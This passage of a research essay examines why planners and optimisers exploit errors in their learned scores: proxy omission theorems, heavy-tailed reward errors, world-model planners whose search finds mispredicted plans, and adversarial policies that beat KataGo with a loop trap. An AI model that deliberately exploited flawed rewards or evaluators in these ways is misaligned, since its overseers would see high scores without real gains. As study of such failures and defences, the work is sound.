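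The planner could learn that something is wrong without representing b. If someone measured how its chosen plans turned out, they would find that plans with higher scores did worse. But the measurement would have to include b.

### Why an omitted feature would be tied to the score

The figure of −1.5 was an assumption. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains how a similar connection can arise from limited resources. In its model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. A robot receives a *proxy* objective that includes only J of them, where J < L. The human's true utility U and the proxy are both continuous, and each rises whenever any attribute it includes rises. The feasible states are those with C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that also rises with every attribute, so having more of one thing eventually means having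 less of another. Each attribute has a lower bound.

The robot then improves the proxy score step by step, eventually getting arbitrarily close to the best feasible score. The paper's first theorem is that if the state of the world settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

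That needn't be a disaster, since the lower bound may be tolerable. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which it is a disaster. Suppose that for every level of utility u, however low, the feasible states worth at least u to the human form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Then for any proxy that omits an attribute, the robot eventually brings true utility down to any given u or below, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the compactness condition fails, some proxy and some path of improvement avoid this result.

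Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a more intuitive condition that guarantees compactness. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility that an extra unit brings, divided by the resources that it uses up:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

It is enough that this ratio never rises as the attribute grows and eventually falls towards zero, that U and C are each a sum of one term per attribute, and that each extra unit of any attribute uses at least some fixed minimum of resources.

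Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

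Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at about 6.8 each, and nothing can fall below zero. Total utility is then about 17.6. As the software moves resources towards revenue and engagement, total utility rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. The software continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two reach zero. The proxy is then at its highest, but total utility has fallen to about 14.1.

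Someone who watched the first half of this process would have concluded that the proxy worked well. The illustration with 1,000 plans has no such early stage, because its omitted feature does more harm than good from the start. In both cases, though, the planner or robot has no information about the omitted feature, and raising the score reduces that feature.

The theorem doesn't cover every omission. A feature that doesn't compete for resources with anything in the score is more like the b that was unrelated to a, and a search will leave it alone. The theorem also describes the eventual outcome, so a planner that compares a few modest changes to the world may stop while its proxy is still doing some good.

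Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. In the first, the robot keeps every omitted attribute at its current level, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This would be hard for a planner with an omission error, because it cannot hold constant something it doesn't represent. In the second, the human replaces the proxy at regular intervals with one based on the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. This guarantees progress until the most sensitive attributes no longer differ, provided the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough. Without the assumption about waste, the human's safest choice is to switch the robot off immediately. In both remedies, the information about what is missing comes from outside the planner.

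### Do unspecified variables go to extremes?

A participant in the 2023 forum discussion made a similar point, which they credited to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In their paraphrase, an optimisation process that leaves out some of the variables you care about will probably set them to extreme values.

Another participant objected that deep learning doesn't behave this way. Training optimises a neural network very hard, yet most of its parameters stay at moderate values. In the theoretical limit of very wide networks, the average change in a parameter goes to zero. A trained system also doesn't necessarily pursue the quantity its training optimised. Training pushed GPT-3, a language model, to predict text with as little error as possible, but GPT-3 doesn't pick the most predictable text when allowed to choose its own training material. Similarly, people's visual systems learn to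 predict what they will see, but people don't spend their days in dark rooms, where that would be easy to predict.

The point about parameters doesn't really answer Russell, because the variables he had in mind are features of the world, such as the well-being of a community. A network whose parameters are all moderate can still give its highest score to a plan that ruins something the network leaves out. The examples of GPT-3 and the dark rooms are stronger, because they suggest that heavy optimisation in training doesn't by itself produce a system that searches for whatever maximises the training objective. But a planner, as defined here, searches for high scores when it runs, whether its developers wrote the search or it learned one. The theorem applies to the score that this search maximises.

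The objection does point to a gap between the theorem and actual planners. The theorem assumes that the robot gets as close as possible to the best score in the whole feasible set, but a planner usually takes the best of the options its proposer suggested. How extreme the omitted features become then depends on how hard the planner searches.

### Measuring how hard a planner searches

Researchers often measure the pressure of a search in *bits*. Choosing the best of n random plans applies log₂ n bits, so each doubling of n adds one bit. Choosing the best of two plans applies one bit, the best of 1,000 about 10, and the best of a million about 20.

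The measure gives an upper limit on how much a search can favour any kind of plan. If a fraction p of the proposer's plans carry some flaw, the winner carries it with probability at most n·p, because at least one of the n candidates must carry the flaw for the winner to have it. A planner needs about 20 bits to find a flaw that occurs in only one plan in a million.

This somewhat supports the view that ordinary planning is fairly safe. In the post on decision-influences, Turner accepts that nobody can avoid the optimizer's curse entirely but argues that it comes in degrees. His example is a person who chooses among three research directions and underrates one because they were grumpy when they considered it. That choice applies about 1.6 bits of selection. The person may pick the wrong direction, but three candidates are unlikely to include one that is disastrously overrated. Turner also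 expects reflective agents to avoid lines of thought that would fool them.

The limit applies only to a single round of random proposals. The stacking robot's software and MuZero's training both base new proposals on the best of the earlier ones, so the bits can accumulate from round to round. A flaw that was one in a million among the original proposals may be common after a few rounds.

### Heavy-tailed errors

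The number of bits also doesn't determine how much of the winner's score is error. In the weighting-error example, half of the winning score was error at every level of search. Searching harder still led to better plans. The winner was worth 2.29 on average with 1,000 plans, and it would be worth about 3.44 with a million.

That result depended on normally distributed errors, which are very rarely huge. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a huge value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the true value *a* still has a standard normal distribution, but the chance that the error *e* exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1. Among 1,000 plans, the largest error is typically around 38. True values differ by only a few points, so the planner nearly always picks the plan with the largest error. That plan has a very high score, but its expected true value is less than 0.1,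 barely above the 0 expected from a plan chosen at random. With a million plans, the expected true value is lower still.

The top score is therefore a poor guide, but a planner that knew both distributions could do much better. It would prefer a plan that scores 4 to one that scores 38, because a true value of 38 is practically impossible, so that score must be almost entirely error. This is the Bayesian correction again, but here it reverses the ranking. The correction fails if the planner assumes normal errors, because it would then count half of the 38 as true value.

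Developers who train a language model on a learned reward often penalise it for drifting too far from the original model. Kwa and colleagues proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, some models can earn an extremely high reward while drifting only slightly and being no more useful than before. They also proved that relaxing the penalty makes the model more useful when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. The existing reward models they examined appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warned that future sources of reward might not.

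### Targeting, selection and noticing

| Type of error | Can the planner target it? | Does search select for it? | Can the planner notice it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission unrelated to the score | No | No. It appears in chosen plans as often as in all plans. | Not from its own features |
| Omission tied to the score | No, but it can target the feature that accompanies the flaw | Yes, if the score rises as the omitted feature gets worse, and more so as search gets harder | Not from its own features, though measured outcomes can reveal a problem |
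| Weighting error with light tails | Yes, by favouring the overrated feature | Yes, but a harder search can still find better plans | Possibly. It has the relevant features but needs a reason to distrust the score. |
| Weighting error with heavy tails | Yes, by favouring the overrated feature | Yes. With enough search, the winning score is almost all error. | Possibly, if it treats an implausibly high score as a warning |

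## Experiments with planners that search a learned model

The forum defender bet that, of 10,000 generated face images, the five that a face classifier scored highest would still be faces. The classifier isn't adversarially robust, so it would give very high scores to some patterns that look nothing like a face, but the generator turns almost any random input into a natural-looking picture.

The opponent expected the same result but found it less reassuring, because choosing the best of 10,000 applies only about 14 bits of selection. If it takes n bits to fool the classifier through the generator, a search that applies fewer than n bits is safe, but a stronger one may not be. The opponent accepted that n might be very large, but neither side measured it.

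### Searching an image generator with gradients

A *gradient* search can optimize the classifier's score much more strongly without generating more pictures. It computes how a small change to the generator's input would change the score, then moves the input in the direction that raises it.

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, used the image generator StyleGAN to make pictures that changed a classifier's answer. They started from an ordinary generated picture and repeatedly adjusted either its style inputs, which control things like pose and colouring, or its noise inputs, which control fine detail. With a classifier that labelled faces as male or female, changing the answer took an average of 6.2 updates to the noise or 7.3 to the style. Human judges could hardly tell the results from natural images.

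The defender was right that the pictures would stay natural. The trouble is that a natural-looking picture can still get a badly wrong score.

A handful of gradient updates can find larger classifier errors than thousands of random draws. Suppose a generator takes 512 random numbers, each from a standard normal distribution, and the classifier's error grows steadily in one direction of that input space. The best of 10,000 random inputs will lie about 3.85 units out in that direction. A gradient search can move 8 units, which a random draw would reach about once in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ attempts, equivalent to roughly 50 bits of selection. The input still looks fairly ordinary because its total length rises only from about 22.6 to about 24.

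*Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning* (Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2022) tests image classifiers on pictures altered through a generator. An earlier method, which changes only the generator's input, often turned the picture into a picture of something else, so the classifier may have been right to change its answer. The paper's own method also adjusts the generator's weights while keeping the picture close to the original. It lowered one classifier's accuracy from 77.1% to 57.7%, while people still labelled 90% of a sample correctly, against 95% for real photographs. A standard attack that altered individual pixels lowered the same classifier's accuracy to 2.4%. Staying close to what a generator produces may therefore offer some protection, although the two attacks also had different limits on how far they could change a picture.

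Both studies used generators and classifiers that had learned separately, so a defender of the shared-feature argument could object that the classifiers were easy to fool because they lacked the generator's knowledge. That objection doesn't apply to a planner whose search and scores depend on the same world model.

### How a search exploits a world model

The stacking robot's software, described at the start, searches with the cross-entropy method (CEM). Such a search can exploit a world model in four steps:

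1. The world model learns from recorded movements. Its predictions are good near those movements and worse elsewhere.
2. The search tries action sequences that no one recorded. For some of them, the model predicts an outcome closer to the goal than the real one, and for others an outcome further away.
3. The search keeps the sequences with the lowest predicted cost, which favours the first group.
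4. The next batch lies close to the survivors, so it contains more sequences with the same kind of error.

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that the usual planning objective does not keep actions or their predicted states near the recorded data. Errors also build up within a single plan, because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state.

Only the evaluator's scores guide this planner's proposals. If exploitation required a proposer sensitive to something its evaluator couldn't detect, this planner would be safe.

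### When a longer search makes the plan worse

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested this by executing the planner's current plan in a simulator after every round of search. One of their world models was DINO-WM, which predicts future states in the feature space of a fixed, pretrained image encoder. In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. Over 148 problems, the success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling throughout.

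By round 30, the planner no longer solved 52% of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved. The researchers could compare the earlier plan with the failing one in 61 of these cases, and the failing plan had the lower predicted cost in all of them.

They also measured how much of a difference in predicted cost between candidates carried over to the true cost. The share fell from 85% at round 10 to 44% at round 20, so by then the search was selecting mostly on error, as the optimizer's curse built up from round to round.

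Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI, a second common search method, which averages the candidates, weighting each according to its score. In seven combinations, the planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems it had solved at some point. In the other six it lost at most 8%, including two in which it lost none. How much a planner exploits its model evidently depends heavily on the model and the task.

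Tian and colleagues traced the problem on Wall to a mistake in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed it moving only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicted half the true change in position for each action. The search exploited this error with plans that used very large actions. When they fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.82.

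This was a weighting error. The planner represented the agent's position and the size of each action, but it predicted the relationship between them wrongly and used that prediction to score plans. It was also selection in the sense used earlier, since CEM had no built-in bias towards large actions and moved towards them only because they scored well.

Limiting actions to the range seen in training helped only partly. On Wall, it cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the share stayed at 16%. There, the search combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

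### Can the planner catch its own bad plans?

The model's own predictions were almost no help in identifying which plans would fail. Tian and colleagues measured how often a score ranked a successful plan above a failed one, where guessing gives 0.5. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on the cube task. Measures of how unusual the predicted states looked did little better, reaching at most 0.63. This makes sense because the search had already selected plans whose predicted endings looked good.

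But the planner had more information than its cost was using. Tian and colleagues trained a small network g on recorded transitions to work out the actions from two successive latent states. They then applied it to the states that the world model predicted and added a penalty for any mismatch:

new cost = predicted cost + λ · (1/H) Σ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖²

H is the number of blocks of actions in the plan, s(aₜ) is the sum of the five actions in block t, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network recovers the sum rather than the individual actions because two states don't reveal the order of the actions between them. The penalty raised success from 0.39 to 0.76 on Wall, without any correction to the world model, and from 0.64 to 0.79 on the cube task.

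This gives some support to the second premise of the no-exploitation argument. An evaluator that uses the planner's own features can catch many of its bad plans, but it did so only after researchers trained it to. The original cost function used the same features and gave those plans low costs. On planners that already failed few problems, adding the evaluator brought no significant gain and sometimes seemed to do harm, as on one block-pushing task where success fell from 0.67 to 0.52.

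How well a check works also depends on whether it was trained on real or predicted transitions. *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. A world model receives the action as an input, so its predicted state can contain traces of that action that real states don't. A network trained on predicted transitions may then recover the actions almost perfectly from those transitions but fail on real ones. If Tian and colleagues had trained their check on the model's predictions, it might have missed the same errors as the model and approved the bad plans.

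The more familiar defence is an *ensemble*, a set of world models trained separately for the same task. Their predictions tend to disagree more where training data are sparse, so a planner that penalises disagreement avoids many plans that only one model overrates. On Wall, an ensemble of five predictors achieved a success rate of 0.61, compared with 0.39 for a single model and 0.76 for the action check. An ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members make in the same way, and models trained on the same mislabelled positions are likely to share some errors.

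### Searching the world model with gradients

A gradient planner shares even more with its evaluator than CEM does, because it improves a plan by following the gradient of the evaluator's cost, which it computes by backpropagating through the world model.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between a plan's true distance from the goal and the distance the model predicted. On PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a goal in a maze, the gap grew steadily as gradient planning continued, while there was almost no gap with CEM. Tian and colleagues also found that CEM lost no solved problems on PointMaze with a DINO-WM model. CEM's apparent robustness on PointMaze doesn't carry over to Wall.

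Agrawal and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they ran the gradient planner, executed its plans in a simulator, and retrained the model on what really happened. In the second, they altered recorded states and actions slightly in whatever direction most increased the model's prediction error, and trained it to predict correctly anyway. The planners could replan as they went, and their success rates were:

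| Task | Gradient planning | After retraining on its own plans | After training on worst-case changes | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Block pushing (Push-T) | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

The first remedy resembles what the forum defender expected to happen naturally, which was that the evaluator would learn from the results of the planner's own plans. It helped on one task out of three, and the gap between prediction and reality did not shrink. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more coverage isn't enough. The worst-case training made the cost change more smoothly with the actions, which seems to have left fewer false minima for the search to settle in.

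Some gradient planners let the search adjust the intermediate states of a plan as well as its actions. In *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) found that they could take states far from the goal, move them a tiny distance along the gradient, and make the model predict that the agent would reach the goal in a single step without doing anything. Their planner avoids this problem by ignoring gradients with respect to the states it feeds into the model, while still using those with respect to actions. It also occasionally refines the actions on a full prediction from the real starting state. The planner raised success by up to 10% over existing planners in less than half the computing time.

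### Failures that have nothing to do with exploitation

A planner can also fail because it never tried a good plan. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by using the planner's own cost function to score known solutions to tasks. If the known solution scored better than every plan CEM had tried, the search was at fault; otherwise, the evaluator had scored a bad plan above a good one.

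On a set of Push-T tasks, the known solution scored better than all 900 recorded candidates in 17 of CEM's 20 failures, which suggests that most of these failures called for a better search. On Metaworld, a collection of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, the known solution never scored better than CEM's candidates, so the evaluator needed to be improved.

Jia and colleagues explain the difference with a version of the optimizer's curse. They write the predicted cost as the cost of the real outcome plus an error, and let σ measure the part of the error that varies between candidates. If the errors average zero, are independent of the real costs and have light tails, the chosen plan's real cost exceeds the best available one by at most

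2σ√(2 ln N)

on average, where N is the number of candidates. With 9,000 candidates, the limit is about 8.5σ. When σ is small, the planner chooses nearly the best plan it has seen, so a failure means that it saw no good one. When σ is large, the winner is mostly the most overrated candidate. CEM breaks one assumption of the proof because its later candidates depend on earlier errors, but two further experiments fit the explanation. When Jia and colleagues made the search four times larger, the cost of the real outcomes fell only on tasks where the search had been at fault. And when they reduced the numerical precision of the Push-T models, leaving everything else alone, most failures there became scoring failures.

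*IMWM* (2026) also found that the search is sometimes the problem. It replaced the learned model with perfect predictions and kept the search budget the same. The planner hardly improved, and on one task it did worse.

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) found that replanning can hide a weak evaluator. On PointMaze, one planner succeeded in 91% of episodes when it could replan. When it ran a full-sized search for a single plan, its top-scored candidate succeeded 75.7% of the time, while a random candidate from the same final batch succeeded 76.9% of the time. The score helped the search reach a good region but didn't identify the best plan there.

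With a smaller search, the final batch contained a successful plan in 90.3% of episodes. The top-scored plan succeeded in 56.2%, compared with 34.0% for a random one, so choosing by score was better than chance but often missed a plan that would have worked. A high success rate with replanning is weak evidence about whether a planner's individual plans exploit its evaluator, because the next camera image may reveal a mistake before it ruins the episode.

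### Keeping the proposals close to past successes

The forum defender's preferred planner takes its candidates from past successes and chooses the highest-scoring one. Jia and colleagues built a very similar planner. For each new task, it retrieved stretches of recorded demonstrations that began and ended in about the right place.

On Push-T, where the evaluator was fairly accurate, adding retrieved demonstrations to CEM's candidates raised the number of tasks solved from 62 to 78 out of 96 with one model, and from 68 to 82 with another. On Metaworld, using the world model to choose among the retrieved demonstrations solved at most 87 of 168 new tasks, while averaging the nearest 30 without the model solved 127. The evaluator there was so unreliable that choosing with it gave worse results, even though all the candidates came from real demonstrations.

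A diffusion planner builds the preference for familiar plans into the world model. Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in many small steps. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, trained one to produce whole sequences of states and actions at once. The same model therefore proposes the actions and predicts their consequences. A second network estimates the reward of each partly finished plan, and its gradient shifts the plan towards higher estimated reward as the noise is removed.

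Diffusion planning addresses one cause of exploitation, because the model pulls each plan back towards behaviour in its training data. Janner and colleagues reported much better results in mazes than MPPI, but MPPI used the maze's true dynamics, so it had no prediction errors to exploit. The comparison is therefore rather weak evidence that diffusion planning prevents exploitation, though it is good evidence that it helps with long routes. The reward network also remains a separate evaluator, and following its gradient through a generator is much the same procedure that fooled the image classifiers.

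Later designs still include precautions. *MODIP* (2026) combines a diffusion model that proposes actions with a latent world model that evaluates them. Its training keeps the world model accurate over the whole planning horizon to reduce the risk of model exploitation and overestimated values.

### Do actors absorb their critics' errors?

In the blue-diamond argument, the actor picks up a bias from the critic during training. For one common family of methods, it is easy to see how. The software adjusts the actor in the direction that increases the critic's estimate Q̂(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. If the estimate is the true value Q plus an error ε, then

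∇ₐQ̂ = ∇ₐQ + ∇ₐε

so the actor climbs the slope of the error together with the slope of the true value.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found that a critic's estimates were higher than the rewards the actor went on to earn in simulated hopping and walking tasks. To correct this, they trained two critics and used the lower estimate. An average overestimate doesn't by itself prove that the actor favoured overrated actions, since a critic could overrate every action equally.

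Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, came closer to testing that. They trained one actor-critic system normally and a second only on the first one's records. The second did much worse, even when both learned from the same data at the same time. Its critic gave unrealistic values to actions that weren't in the records, and its actor came to favour those actions. The first system could correct such errors by trying the actions and learning from the results, but the second couldn't try them.

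This counts against the forum defender's argument that an actor receives no feedback about anything absent from its training. In these methods, the critic scores whatever action the actor currently proposes, even if it has never been tried, so the actor is trained on the critic's guesses about untried actions. However, those guesses are about how to move a leg, which is very different from planning to counterfeit money. The actor and critic were also separate networks, so the experiments show that an actor can learn the critic's errors, but they don't test what happens when the two share features.

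### Is the prediction wrong, or the distance?

The evaluator in a latent planner predicts a plan's outcome and measures how far that outcome is from the goal, and either step can fail. Researchers can tell the two failures apart by executing the plan and applying the same distance measure to the real result.

On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues found that the distance ranked a success above a failure 94% of the time when applied to real outcomes and 54% of the time when applied to predictions, so almost all the error came from the predictions. Zhang and Li instead measured regret, which is 0 for a planner that always picks the best candidate and 1 for one that picks at random. On PointMaze, replacing predictions with real outcomes cut regret from 0.61 to 0.06. On Push-T, it cut regret only from 0.58 to 0.53, so even with perfect predictions the planner would have chosen badly among its final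 candidates.

Several papers trace failures to the distance measure or to how the planner uses it. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) studies a planner that reached 94.0% of goals 25 steps away but 26.0% of goals 100 steps away. It concludes that the model needed no improvement. Of three versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions was the best at reaching distant goals.

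*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) describes a planner that minimises plain latent distance and stops near a wall when the goal is on the other side. The agent looks close to the goal there, but it may have to move away from the goal to reach the door. With a measure based on how reachable the goal is, the planner can use the same world model to plan a route through the doorway.

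Vesessook and Yang's *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (ICML 2026) also examined which predicted state a planner should score. Many planners predict a long sequence, execute only its first part, and then plan again, but they score the state at the end of the full sequence, which the robot may never reach. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part restored performance on Push-T and on an ordinary two-room task. On a harder version with a misleading door, planning with the best distance-based score reached only 26.5%. Giving the planner intermediate waypoints and a local controller raised this to between 78.8% and 92.7%.

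These are weighting errors, because the latent state held enough information for the task and using it differently worked much better. They are not necessarily exploitation, since a planner that stops at a wall because that position looks close to the goal would do so after a short search as well as a long one.

### Few clear cases of omission

If perfect predictions barely help on Push-T, the distance may give the wrong weight to details that the latent state contains, or the latent state may lack those details. Hara and Suzuki's stacking robot shows that the second is possible, because its latent state located the hand too imprecisely for the task.

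Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring omissions across planners. They measured how much a real change in the latent state reveals about the action that caused it. If it reveals little, the latent state may omit differences that matter for the task. Across three tasks, this measure tracked planning success much better than ordinary prediction error.

Searching harder favours plans that exploit an omission only if the missing detail is related to the score. To test this, researchers could remove a known feature from the encoder's output, arrange for plans with better predicted scores to do worse on that feature, and measure the feature separately as the search gets longer. None of the planner studies described here ran this test. The exploited errors they found involved things the planner did represent, such as how far an action would move the agent.

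## Experiments with game programs that use one network to propose and judge moves

Unlike the planners in the previous section, a Go program with the rules built in can go wrong only in how it judges positions and which moves it considers. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, an open-source program that learned only by playing against itself. It became the strongest publicly available Go program, and researchers then trained opponents to beat it.

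In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Those empty points are the group's *liberties*. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How the search combines the two outputs

Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo uses one network, in which a shared trunk feeds a policy output that proposes moves and a value output that judges positions.

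A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search combines the two. It builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. On each *visit*, it follows the tree down from the top, adds one new position, and runs the network on it. When it is KataGo's turn in the tree, the search follows the move c with the highest

V̄(c) + α · π(c) · √(S − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V̄(c) is the average value of the positions examined after c, and π(c) is the probability from the policy output. S(c) is the number of positions examined after c, S is the total number examined from the current point, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same network to find the replies that look worst for KataGo. When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move with the most visits.

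Suppose α is 1 and the search has examined 101 positions. An attacking move has an average value of 0.6, a probability of 50% and 50 positions behind it, so it scores about 0.70. A defensive move has an average value of 0.5, a probability of 1% and one position behind it, so it scores 0.55 and the search passes it over. If the defensive move's probability were 20%, it would score 1.5 and the search would try it next.

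An error in the shared features can therefore make the value output rate a dangerous position as safe and make the policy output give the defence such a low probability that the search hardly explores it. The search may also miss the opponent's attack, because it uses the same network to predict the opponent's moves.

Training fits KataGo's value output to the results of finished games, but KataGo plays both sides of those games. If neither side finds the moves that would capture a certain kind of group, the group survives, and training on the result can lead the value output to rate such groups as safe.

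### Training an attacker

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo. The program was smaller than KataGo but of the same type, and it started from random weights. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. During its search, it predicted KataGo's replies by sampling from KataGo's policy output. It first played early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally the strongest with more and more search.

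The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass, then passed too, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% after its final move, but it won only 1.2% of them. A hand-written rule against passing too early stopped this attacker completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. They also tested it against the unpatched program:

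| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

By their estimate, KataGo with a little over 128 visits is already stronger than any human. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker was a weak Go player. It lost to human amateurs and ranked about as high as a novice on a public Go server.

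### The loop

The second attacker wins by capturing a closed ring of KataGo's stones. It first places a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo forms the ring by surrounding it. The attacker then slowly encircles the ring while KataGo plays elsewhere. In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, this took more than 100 moves, and KataGo could have saved the ring at almost any point. They think a player with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

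One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then on the public server, and won a game in which the bot began with nine extra stones. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

The trained attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it had not trained against either program. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The error evidently isn't specific to KataGo's weights.

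### Does the network represent the loop?

To find out how KataGo processes these positions, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of boards that differed by a stone or two, with the loop complete on one board and broken on the other. The change hardly affected the true state of the game, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. A few groups of units in layer 26 of the network responded strongly to the difference. Training KataGo on looped positions changed the activity of the same units.

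This suggests a weighting error, because the network does distinguish a loop from a broken loop. KataGo's creator suspects that information travels round the loop without the network detecting that it has returned to where it started. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) instead describes the problem as a failure to represent cyclic shapes. Both descriptions could be right if the network responds to loops but lacks a feature that reliably separates safe loops from loops that will be captured. Part of the error would then come from that missing feature. The comparison of internal activity can't settle this, and it doesn't prove that the units in layer 26 cause the misjudgement.

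### What self-play had missed

KataGo had played about 57 million training games before the attack, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either weakness in that time. Loops of this kind are very uncommon in normal play.

People had found other weaknesses, including ladders, which are long forced chases across the board that beginners learn early, and a family of complicated openings in which a few unusual moves are crucial. Self-play had not reliably fixed these weaknesses, so KataGo's developers gave the network a hand-written ladder calculation and added many of the opening variations to its training.

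More self-play would probably not have removed the loop error either. Tseng and colleagues trained two new programs by self-play, tested them throughout training, and found that the programs became more vulnerable to the original loop attacker as they grew stronger. They suggest that playing an opponent with exactly the same strength and reasoning does little to make a program explore, so it can settle on a way of judging groups that fails badly on loops.

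They also trained an attacker starting from KataGo's own weights, which roughly tests whether KataGo's knowledge is enough to find its own error. The attacker failed to beat KataGo, and its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps. Their other attackers had made clear progress by that point.

An attacker that Wang and colleagues started from an early version of KataGo was more successful, but only against the patched program. It set up standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass. The patch, a hand-written rule against early passing, forced KataGo to move. The attacker had learned enough to exploit this rule, but it lost to the unpatched program, whose errors it was more likely to share.

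Both results fit the view that a planner has trouble finding errors in its own knowledge. But they come from only two training runs, and the attacker that began with KataGo's weights might have succeeded eventually.

### Does deeper search repair the error?

With unlimited search, KataGo would never make a mistake, because it could follow every line of play to the end of the game and see who won. A planner with a learned world model could still make mistakes, because its search reaches only predicted outcomes, which may be wrong.

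Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games that an earlier version of their attacker had won. Each was KataGo's last chance to save the game. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten with the 1,600 visits it had used in those games, but a winning move in eight with 500,000 visits.

The fully trained attacker set its traps further ahead. In its games against KataGo with ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to escape came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the games with less search. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits on each. It still chose a losing move every time.

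If each player has 200 legal moves at every turn, there are more than 10¹⁸ possible sequences of eight moves. A billion visits can cover only a tiny fraction of them, and the network's own outputs determine which ones the search examines.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions taken from the attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against a version that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against that version with 4,096 visits. The attacker still captured loops, but it formed them in a different part of the board.

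Tseng and colleagues tested this defence in later versions of KataGo, which had received more than twice as much of the special training. They also tried two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and training the attacker to beat the new KataGo.

The third defence was a different kind of network. KataGo's standard network is convolutional, so it combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer. KataGo's developer had proposed that such a network learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With enough search, the program played at about the level of top human professionals.

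They trained at least one new attacker against each defence:

| Defence | New attack | Defended program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, to December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same program | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions in training, to May 2024 | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop, final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
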